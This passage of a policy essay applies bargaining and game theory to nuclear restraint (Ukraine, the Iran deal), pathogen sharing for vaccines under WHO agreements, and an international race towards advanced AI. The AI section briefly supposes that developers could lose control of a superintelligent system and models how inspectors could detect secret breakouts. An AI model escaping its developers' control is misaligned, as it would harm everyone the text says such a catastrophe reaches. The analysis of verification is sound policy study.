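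Russia's breach means that countries will want more in return for giving up their nuclear weapons. Suppose a country values its weapons at 6, and another offers it aid worth 2 and a security assurance that would be worth 10 if honoured. The country accepts if it thinks the assurance has at least a 40% chance of being honoured. If its confidence falls to 20%, the offer is worth 4, and the aid has to double for the country to accept. A treaty that commits allies to fight would be more credible than another memorandum, but few governments will offer one to a country that might need it soon.

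### The Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and to limit its stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms for 15 years. It also removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. American officials estimated that, with these steps, Iran would need a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

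The other parties to the Iran nuclear deal were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. They lifted their main nuclear sanctions in January 2016. If one of them complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto, which normally blocks sanctions, would restore them. This made the threat against Iran credible, but if the United States broke its promises, Iran had no comparable threat and could only resume its nuclear work.

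President Barack Obama's negotiators kept most other disputes out of the nuclear deal with Iran, including Iran's support for armed groups in the region. President Donald Trump objected to this narrow scope and to the fact that some limits would expire. In May 2018, he withdrew from the deal and began restoring sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. His administration then made 12 demands, which covered missiles and regional conflicts as well as uranium. It was in effect seeking a much broader deal, which Iran refused.

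Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then broke them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Critics of the deal see this as proof that Iran wanted the option of a bomb all along. Supporters answer that Iran complied while it received the benefits and for a year after the United States withdrew them. If everyone had complied, the limits on enrichment and stockpiles would have lasted until 2031, although those on centrifuges would have begun to loosen earlier. The deal was therefore delaying Iran's nuclear program, but nobody can know what Iran would have done when the limits expired.

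The penalties eventually included military force. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions that September. American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

In June 2026, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, while the United States waived sanctions and let Iran sell oil immediately. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, the head of the IAEA said the memorandum required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final agreement.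 RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree On Roadmap Toward Reaching Final Deal, Mediators Say* reports that mediators soon announced a plan to reach that agreement within 60 days, and that the plan also covered shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and fighting in Lebanon.

The dispute over shipping caused the whole package to collapse. *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, describes American strikes on 7 and 8 July, which Washington called a response to Iranian attacks on commercial ships. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, three weeks after signing it, and Iran accused the United States of violating it. The memorandum expired on 17 August, and MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reports that the peace talks it provided for never took place.

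In September, Qatar proposed another exchange, in which the United States would end its naval blockade and Iran would make nuclear concessions. Ben Ari (2026) reports in *‘Trump is trapped’* that talks remained stuck. By 10 November, Trump was calling the war "effectively over" while Iran denied that any talks were planned, according to Euronews' *Trump says Iran war ‘effectively over’ as Tehran denies planned talks* (2026).

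The IAEA still did not know what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors had not visited the bombed sites since June 2025, and that in the previous quarter they had inspected only an undamaged power station. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, so Iran may be less able to make new material than before the war. But outsiders know much less about the material it already has than they did under the 2015 deal.

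### Concessions that a state can take back

Ukraine and Iran both exchanged nuclear restraint for promises that the other side later broke. Iran could respond by enriching uranium again, whereas Ukraine could not recover its warheads. Being able to reverse a concession helps a country enforce the bargain and reduces the risk it bears if the other side breaks its promises.

| Concession | How the state that made it could take it back |
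|---|---|
| American sanctions waivers for Iran | By a presidential decision |
| Centrifuges that Iran put into storage | By reinstalling them over several months |
| Enriched uranium that Iran sent to Russia | By producing it again |
| Warheads that Ukraine sent to Russia | By starting a new weapons programme |
| Reactor fuel that Russia delivered to Ukraine | It could not, once Ukraine had the fuel |
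| Indefinite extension of the NPT | By leaving the treaty with three months' notice |

A state that makes an irreversible concession should try to get something irreversible in return at the same time. Splitting the exchange into small steps limits the loss if the other side stops delivering, and Ukraine traded its warheads for fuel in roughly this way. The security assurance it received could not be split into steps, because it mattered most after the last warhead had left, when Ukraine had nothing more to withhold.

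Dividing a concession into steps works less well if the weapons are not equally valuable. The last few may be enough to deter an attack, so a state with ten might sell eight but refuse to sell the last two.

Restraint in a repeated game requires that each side be able to retaliate. Reversible concessions make this possible, but they are worth less to the side that receives them. Suppose a foreign company can build a factory in Iran for $10 million and earn $3 million a year until sanctions return. If sanctions have a 10% chance of returning at the end of each year, the factory operates for ten years on average and earns $30 million. If the chance is 40%, it operates for two and a half years on average and earns $7.5 million, so the company doesn't build it. The French oil company Total signed a large gas contract with Iran in 2017 and pulled out the next year because of American sanctions.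 A government that can easily restore sanctions may therefore have to offer more relief to get the same nuclear limits.

Sanctions relief can become harder to withdraw if people in the country that grants it come to depend on it. The United States kept its general ban on trade with Iran under the 2015 deal, so few American exporters lost business when Trump withdrew. Boeing, which had a special licence to sell aircraft to Iran, was an exception. By Putnam's reasoning, a deal that gave more American firms a stake might have been harder to abandon, although it would also have been harder to get through Congress.

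Information is another concession that a state cannot take back. Iran may fear that if it shows inspectors where its uranium is, an enemy will use the information to choose targets. This could be one reason it kept important sites closed until a final deal. Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad under any agreement, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Since 2018, it has had reason to fear that sanctions relief would end and it would not get the uranium back.

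A third country could hold Iran's uranium and return it if the United States restores sanctions without cause. Iran's concession would then be about as easy to reverse as the American one. But the third country would have to decide who had broken the agreement first, and the United States would have to accept that Iran might get the uranium back.

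## What has come of tying pathogen samples to vaccines?

A country that sends a virus sample abroad, or publishes the virus's genetic sequence, cannot take it back, just as Ukraine could not recover its warheads after giving them up. Laboratories use samples and sequences to track how a virus is changing and to design tests and vaccines. Many dangerous outbreaks start in poorer countries, while most of the companies that can make a new vaccine quickly are in richer ones. Each side can withhold what the other needs, so a deal that exchanges samples for vaccines could leave both better off. But the poorer country has to send its sample months before the vaccines arrive, and by then every government wants them for its own people.

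The source country also loses leverage as a virus spreads. Once infected travellers reach the countries with vaccine factories, laboratories there can take samples from their own patients. A country therefore has the most leverage before a pandemic begins. Indonesia was in that position in 2007, because H5N1 bird flu was killing people there but did not pass easily between people.

### Indonesia's refusal

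For decades, countries had sent influenza samples to a laboratory network run by the World Health Organization (WHO) without asking for anything in return. Devex reports that in late 2006, Indonesian officials learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO had stated in March 2005 that its laboratories should not pass samples on without the supplying country's permission. CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) describes the officials' complaint that laboratories had broken this rule.

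Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 samples. The American Society of International Law quotes an Indonesian minister's prediction of what would happen to rich and poor countries in a pandemic: "they survive and we die". In a joint statement with WHO on 16 February 2007, Indonesia agreed to resume sharing. It sent some samples that May but then withheld others, and an official complained that there was still no fair mechanism, according to WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples*. Indonesia later required recipients to share the benefits, sign a contract for each transfer, and promise not to use the samples commercially, according to The Jakarta Post (2008).

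The refusal was risky for Indonesia too, since foreign laboratories might have been the first to notice that the virus was becoming more contagious. In Oye's terms, the refusal was closer to extortion if Indonesia would have gained from sharing samples anyway, and closer to exchange if the old system gave it little except the chance to buy an expensive vaccine. H5N1 did not cause a pandemic during the dispute, so the refusal did no obvious harm, but nobody could have known that in advance.

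### The influenza framework of 2011

WHO's members began formal work on the problem in May 2007 and adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework four years later. The *PIP Framework* places much firmer duties on companies than on governments.

| Who | What they do | How firm the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Send samples from all cases of influenza with pandemic potential | They "should" do so, "as feasible" |
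| Laboratories in WHO's network | Share samples on standard terms and record where they go | WHO can suspend a laboratory that seriously breaks the terms |
| Vaccine and antiviral makers that receive samples | Choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10% of their pandemic vaccine or reserving 10% at affordable prices | Binding contract with WHO |
| Companies that use the network | Together pay half its running costs, or about $28 million a year at 2010 prices | Annual payment, divided among the companies |

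According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, companies have paid $350 million, and WHO has signed more than 100 contracts with recipients of samples, which can be companies or research institutions. The contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, along with antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Huvos (2026) reports in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* that the money has supported laboratories, regulators and pandemic planning in 86 countries.

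Companies have made the payments, but so far they have only promised the vaccines. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* calls them a virtual stockpile, and there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009 to test the arrangement. The contracts bind the companies, but not the governments of the countries where they have their factories. During the Covid-19 pandemic, India held back vaccine exports and the European Union (EU) blocked a shipment to Australia. A company willing to deliver its 10% could therefore be stopped by a government that blocks exports, which Putnam calls involuntary defection.

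The framework covers physical samples, but *Navigating the policy landscape* points out that genetic sequences fall outside the framework's definition of biological materials. This gap grew as technology changed, because a company that can design a vaccine from a published sequence doesn't need to ask for a sample, and so doesn't need to sign a contract. The framework also doesn't cover seasonal influenza or diseases other than influenza, so it gave poorer countries no claim on Covid-19 vaccines.

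### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The Peninsula reports that developing countries were reluctant to hand over pathogens and data if they might again be cut off from the resulting products. WHO's members had just begun negotiating a broader treaty. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The day before, 124 countries voted for it in committee, none voted against and 11 abstained, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

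Article 12 sets up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Under the text published by WHO (2025), each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% at affordable prices, with some flexibility for different kinds of companies. WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need.

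If participating companies made 5 billion doses in a year, WHO would receive about 1 billion, at least half of them free. That would cover two doses each for 500 million people, well under half the population of sub-Saharan Africa. The share is larger than under the influenza framework, but most of the supply would still go to whoever could pay.

Negotiators left much of the system to an annex. The annex must define which pathogens, samples and sequences the system covers, what the contracts require, and who counts as a "participating manufacturer". It must also reconcile open access to data with ways of tracing who uses it. Under the Pandemic Agreement, all parts of the PABS system must start at the same time, and no country can sign the agreement until WHO's members have adopted the annex. After that, the agreement needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

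### The dispute over the annex

The annex was due in May 2026. Talks in March and April produced no agreement, and on 22 May WHO's members gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two models under discussion in July, one from the Africa Group and one from the EU. Both would use a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, recognised sequence databases and binding contracts. They differ over who holds the samples and data, on what terms others can use them, and when a company starts to owe something in return.

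In the Africa Group's "federated" model, countries or regions would keep the pathogen material and data. A manufacturer would have to accept the provider's terms and sign a contract with WHO before getting access, as Cullinan (2026) explains in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. The company would therefore commit itself before the country gave up something it could not take back.

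The EU calls its model a hybrid. The South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, argues in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) against any hybrid that offers both "open" and "restricted" routes, because the open route removes a company's reason to sign a contract. Suppose signing would cost a company 10, and getting the sequence some other way would cause a delay that costs it 15. The company would sign, but not if an open database eliminated the delay. The South Centre also wants countries' duties to begin only when enough manufacturers have joined, much as the Montreal Protocol took effect only once enough consumers of ozone-depleting chemicals had joined.

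But restrictions that pressure companies can also slow scientists tracking an outbreak. *Strengthening global health security* (2026), from the drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, calls timely sharing indispensable to the goal of having vaccines and treatments within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. Three weeks spent agreeing on access would use up a fifth of that time. Contracts signed in advance would avoid most of the delay for established manufacturers, though not for a new company or a university laboratory.

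Pakistan, speaking for its region, rejected the argument that companies can find sequences anyway. Cullinan quotes its reply that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. This is a fair point about trust, but companies can still get sequences elsewhere, and for a virus that has already spread widely, that may be good enough.

Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should include complete standard contracts or only minimum terms. More than 80 countries had proposed draft contracts by December 2025. With only minimum terms, WHO would have to bargain with each company separately. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts about WHO's bargaining power under the influenza framework.

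The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a deal. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the Brazilian co-chair saw substantial progress on both access and benefits. Countries plan further rounds in January, February and March, and hope to adopt the annex in May 2027.

The United States took no part in the final negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement, after President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025. Its absence makes the bargain less valuable, because several of the leading vaccine companies are American. They could still sign contracts with WHO, but the US government would have no treaty duty to encourage them to do so or to let the doses leave the country.

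Since late 2025, the United States has also been asking individual African countries for access to samples and data as part of the health aid agreements it is negotiating with them. A country that urgently needs money for its clinics may accept, even if African countries would get more by holding out together for vaccines. Each deal gives American companies another way to obtain pathogens without joining the PABS system.

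### Did the link help or hold up the treaty?

Linking samples to vaccines arguably made agreement possible, because it offered developing countries something they had asked for. The *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes the fixed share of production as one of their key requests. Negotiators settled that share before the final day, and the last dispute was over whether companies should have to transfer technology. Without the promise of vaccines, many of these countries would have had little reason to accept a treaty under which they would mainly watch for outbreaks and report what they found.

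Since May 2025, though, the link has clearly delayed the treaty. The annex is the last open issue, and the rest of the agreement, including its provisions on surveillance and supply chains, cannot take legal effect without it. Supporters of the developing countries' position blame the other side for the delay. The South Centre (2026) told WHO's members in May that talks could have ended sooner if they had started from developing countries' proposals. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a few delegations in September saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

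Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the chance of a sharing system. Suppose the rest of the treaty would prevent 2 units of losses a year, and the sharing system would prevent another 3.

- **Start the treaty now.** If this leaves a 30% chance of agreeing on the sharing system three years later, the expected benefit over 20 years is about 55.
- **Wait three years for both.** The benefit is 85 if the talks succeed and nothing if they fail, so waiting is better only if they have at least a 65% chance of success.

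Developing countries have reason to fear the first option. The nuclear powers got the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at once, and the promises they made in return then lost most of their force. But the delay comes from holding up the whole treaty for the annex, not from linking samples to vaccines. Governments could have brought the provisions on supply chains and health workers into force first and held back only the surveillance duties. That would have kept some of the developing countries' leverage with less delay.

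### How fast did countries share?

The lack of a vaccine deal does not seem to have been the main obstacle to sharing pathogen samples, since countries have not followed a pattern of sharing slowly without a deal and quickly with one.

| Outbreak | What happened | Sharing deal in force? |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza, Indonesia, 2007 | Indonesia withheld most samples | No |
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | Vaccine-strain laboratories had the virus within days of its reaching WHO centres | No |
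| H7N9 influenza, China, 2013 | China published sequences the day it reported the first cases | Yes |
| H7N9 influenza, China, 2017–18 | American laboratories waited more than a year for samples they had requested | Yes |
| Covid-19, China, 2020 | A sequence became public on 11 January, more than a week after Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus | No |
| Omicron variant of Covid-19, southern Africa, 2021 | Scientists published sequences within days of spotting the variant | No |

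According to *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*, fast sharing of virus samples in 2009 did not lead to fair access to vaccines. WHO delivered about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but the first did not arrive until 2010, after the main wave had passed in many places. This supports Indonesia's complaint about the old system, but not the idea that countries will always withhold samples unless they are guaranteed vaccines.

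In China in 2020, the main obstacle to early reporting was official control over information, which a promise of vaccines would probably not have changed. South Africa shared its findings on Omicron quickly, and other governments responded by banning flights from the region. By linking travel to reporting in this way, they punished the behaviour everyone wanted. A promise not to impose such bans without good reason might encourage early reporting as much as a promise of vaccines would.

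Six cases are too few to show how much a deal changes the odds of sharing, and the influenza framework may have encouraged sharing in many routine cases that never made the news. *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* notes that an expert review after five years credited the framework with greater confidence and predictability. The 2017–18 delay shows the framework's limits. A government can choose which WHO centre receives its samples, and China has a centre of its own.

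Without a global bargain, countries would probably share samples under separate national rules rather than unconditionally. More than 120 countries have joined the Nagoya Protocol, which took effect in 2014 and lets countries demand a share of the benefits from their genetic resources. Many apply it to human pathogens, so a manufacturer may have to negotiate separately with each country that supplies a virus. *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* reports concern that this could slow access. Under the Pandemic Agreement, countries would set aside national rules that conflict with the PABS system once it starts. A single set of contracts could therefore speed up sharing even with conditions attached, while failure to agree on the annex would leave the slower system of separate national rules in place.

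### Accidents and engineered pathogens

The bargain rewards countries for sharing a pathogen after it appears, but not for preventing its release. The Pandemic Agreement calls for national plans that cover biological risk management in laboratories, including training and safe transport, subject to each country's laws and resources. There are no inspections, and the body that will review how countries carry out the treaty must be "non-punitive". The annex must be consistent with existing rules on biosafety and the export of pathogens, but it need not make them stricter.

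The influenza framework's definition of a virus with pandemic potential includes only viruses found in nature. A draft definition for the annex would cover any pathogen, including an engineered one, that can spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. But a government that had secretly built such a virus would be admitting to a weapons programme if it sent in a sample, and no share of a vaccine would make up for that.

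Sharing can also add to the danger. In 2005, American scientists used a genetic sequence to rebuild the influenza strain that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. As synthetic DNA becomes cheaper, an open database of dangerous sequences helps people who want to make a pathogen as well as those who want to stop one. A system that records who uses the data could discourage misuse, and developing countries already want such records to find out which companies owe them benefits. The same records could therefore serve both aims to some extent, although once someone has copied a sequence, it can circulate without any record.

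The influenza framework already expects anyone who receives the virus strains used to develop vaccines to meet biosafety guidelines. Negotiators could go further with an annex that gives samples only to laboratories that accept outside inspection. This would cover companies and universities that need new samples, but not laboratories that already have dangerous viruses or can make them from published sequences.

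## Can linkage hold back a race for advanced AI?

Training the most capable AI systems takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are much harder to copy than a virus or its genetic sequence. A state that controls the chip supply could therefore demand restraint in return for access, as could a state that controls access to a market where AI companies want to sell. The race is towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people at most or all cognitive work, and then towards superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. Developers might lose control of such a system, or states might fight to stop one another from building it. How much linkage can do depends partly on which game the states are playing, and researchers disagree about that.

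### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who want their country to race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view before rejecting it. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The payoff of 4 is based on the belief that AGI would let its owner dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, since rivals could steal or sabotage the winning system, and they think racing makes a catastrophe more likely. They lower the lone racer's payoff to 3 and the payoff from mutual racing to 1, so that racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is why a race is so likely to cause a war. They call the game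 a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out where one game turns into the other. Suppose that winning the race is worth W, a catastrophe costs D, and the winner loses control of its AI with probability p. If neither state builds the AI, each gets 0. A lone builder gets (1 − p)W − pD on average, so it does better to hold back when

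p > W/(W + D).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a stag hunt once p exceeds 10%. If a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, p has to exceed 50%.

The payoff from losing to a rival does not appear in this formula, so fear of losing cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes trust harder. Suppose winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9 and p is 20%. If losing is worth −1, a state should hold back when it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is worth −5, that threshold rises to 71%.

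Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, are more cautious about cooperation. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, and that each can speed up by neglecting the risks. Both tend to speed up if being first is worth more than the perceived risk. A larger risk makes cooperation more stable, but both may still speed up. They conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the danger. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

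### A leader and a laggard

These models mostly treat the two states as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state be ahead. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses causes none but is less likely to win. A "pause" here amounts to slower, perfectly safe development, because one state eventually wins even if both pause.

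A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let B measure the advantage that racing gives against a state that pauses. If the other state pauses, it is best to pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^−B)(1 − P) − 1.

If the other state races, it is best to pause when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1.

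The table applies these formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and B is 1.5.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

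Equally matched rivals play a stag hunt over a wide range of costs, but the stag hunt disappears when one state is far ahead. The leader prefers to stay safe because it has a good chance of winning that way, while the laggard has little to lose by taking risks. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

In that region, a small penalty on another issue could make the laggard pause. With a leader at 88% and C at 2, the laggard gets 0.12 by pausing and 0.21 by racing, so a trade penalty worth 0.09 would be enough. But these payoffs are fractions of the value of a safe win. If a government thinks superintelligence would make it the dominant power permanently, 9% of that value may be more than all its foreign trade is worth.

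Roussel and colleagues argue that expert warnings, opinion polls and government safety institutes since 2023 show that the perceived C is rising. These developments are evidence that officials worry more, but they do not show how much strategic advantage officials would give up. The model also assumes that both states agree on C and choose only once.

### Racing and pacing over time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing AI, although the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change its speed at any moment, between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. There is no danger as long as the most capable system stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits. Racing means moving at full speed, and pacing means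 keeping level with safety research.

A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster jumps from zero to a constant rate λ once capability passes the safety limit.

| Risk of disaster | Which behaviour is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
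| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

If both companies race instead of pacing, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g and their profits by (1 − g)(α − β). If the risk from racing is smaller than this gain in profits, avoiding it is not worthwhile for the companies, even if they slow down together. A company whose rival is racing would give up more by slowing down alone, so racing can persist above this limit until the risk reaches a second, higher one. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves faster, at g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

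Pacing also has to start before capability is far beyond the safety limit. After that, the companies would give up so much by waiting for safety research to catch up that both prefer to race.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a company's new systems become visible only after a delay L, it can race in secret for that long while its rival paces, gaining a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival cannot close the gap afterwards, because both then move at full speed. The following results use the same numbers and a discount rate of 3. One unit of time is how long a racing company's profit takes to grow about sevenfold if its rival stands still. At a risk of 0.7, pacing can be sustained with a delay of up to 0.2 units. At 0.9 it can be sustained with a delay of 0.6, and at 1 or above with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

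### How people behave in a small race

An online experiment tested whether people take fewer risks in a race when the risks are larger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level.

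A winner could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that players would act more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of attitudes to risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. The rules help to explain why players took risks even at 90%. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe throughout gets 59. A player who instead plays one unsafe round gets about 99 on average, because that round wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback.

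Players seemed to respond to each other instead. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The researchers had not planned either test in advance. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment provides little evidence about shared catastrophes. Still, the results suggest that one visible breach can set off others, which is a reason to respond to small breaches in a measured way.

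### When the punishment comes too late

A trade threat can deter a breach only if the other state can still carry it out afterwards. In the earlier example that linked trade to restraint on a dangerous technology, a state with a discount factor δ of 0.6 would gain 4 by cheating on both issues and lose future cooperation worth 6. Now suppose that with probability q, the cheat achieves a breakout that leaves its rival unable to punish it. The expected loss falls to 6(1 − q), so the link holds only if

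6(1 − q) ≥ 4, or q ≤ 1/3.

If a successful breakout also brings the winner an extra 3 in every later period, the limit on q falls to 0.19. Putting more trade at stake raises the limit. With twice as much trade, a cheating state would gain 5 and lose 10.5, so q could be as high as 0.52. But q cannot exceed 0.78 however large the trade relationship becomes, because a state that breaks out can cheat on trade at the same time.

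But the link holds even if q is 1 when the rival can still close its market after the breakout wins the technology race, because the cheat then loses trade worth 4.5 whatever happens, more than the 4 it gains. This would apply to a country that leads in AI but still needs foreign chips, minerals or customers, but not to one whose AI could replace its imports or force its rivals to trade. People who expect AGI to bring total dominance have the second kind of country in mind.

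The size of q depends on how quickly others detect a breach and how long the breakout takes. Suppose a secret project succeeds if it stays hidden for 12 months, and inspectors are equally likely to find it at any time. To keep q at one third, they have to find such projects within an average of 11 months. If a project needs only six months, that average falls to five and a half. The speed of detection and the size of the lead that a cheat can build therefore limit what any trade threat can do.

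### An agreement with a clock

The time available for detection may shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially makes about 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances. This source of progress shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

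If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Under Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months, a secret project that starts a year into the pause would catch the leader in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would take 5.7 months.

Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that secretly breaks out gets 3.2 if the other does not respond, but if inspectors find the project in time, the other country resumes its own development and both get 1. A breakout is therefore not worth attempting if inspectors have at least a 32% chance of finding it in time. Maintaining that chance costs more when inspectors have less time, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating rather than racing. In the main example, the cost exceeds that limit once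 inspectors have less than 6.9 months to find a breakout, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Countries need two months to respond to a finding | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
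| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The payoffs are illustrative, so the months are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it follows from the growth in computing power. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, which leaves too little time to respond at the assumed cost of monitoring. The 32% that can be enough for deterrence also gives little protection. A country that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed about two times in three, and a government that fears a catastrophe would probably insist on much better odds.

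In Gan's game, a country caught cheating faces only a return to racing. If its rival also imposed a trade penalty worth 1, inspectors would need only a 22% chance of finding the project in time, and the shortest workable window would fall from 6.9 months to 4.4. On Gan's path for computing power, the agreement could last until about month 30, nearly as long as if monitoring cost half as much. A trade penalty can therefore make up for some weakness in inspection, provided that inspectors still find the project before it succeeds.

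### What would bring a leader in?

Monitoring might be cheaper if the chips did some of it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and either report what the chip had done or block forbidden uses.

In their model, a lasting agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth U, and losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first state to defect wins, the agreement is stable when

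U(1 − p)w < 1.

With U at 1.5 and p at 10%, w has to be below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. When p is above 1 − 1/U, which is one third if U is 1.5, the agreement is stable even if the first defector is sure to win any race that doesn't end in catastrophe. (The report prints this threshold as 1/U, which does not follow from its own condition.)

The same comparison shows whether a leader would sign. Suppose U is 1.5, p is 10%, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. Racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, so it refuses an agreement worth 1. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the laggard, so it could give up as much as 0.73 to secure the agreement. The leader would sign if the concession were worth more than 0.08 to it. If both states thought p was 20%, racing would be worth 0.96 to the leader, and it would sign without a concession.

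The laggard might open a market, supply raw materials or accept stricter inspections than the leader does. A benefit that lasts only as long as the agreement would work better than a single payment at signing, which the leader could keep after leaving.

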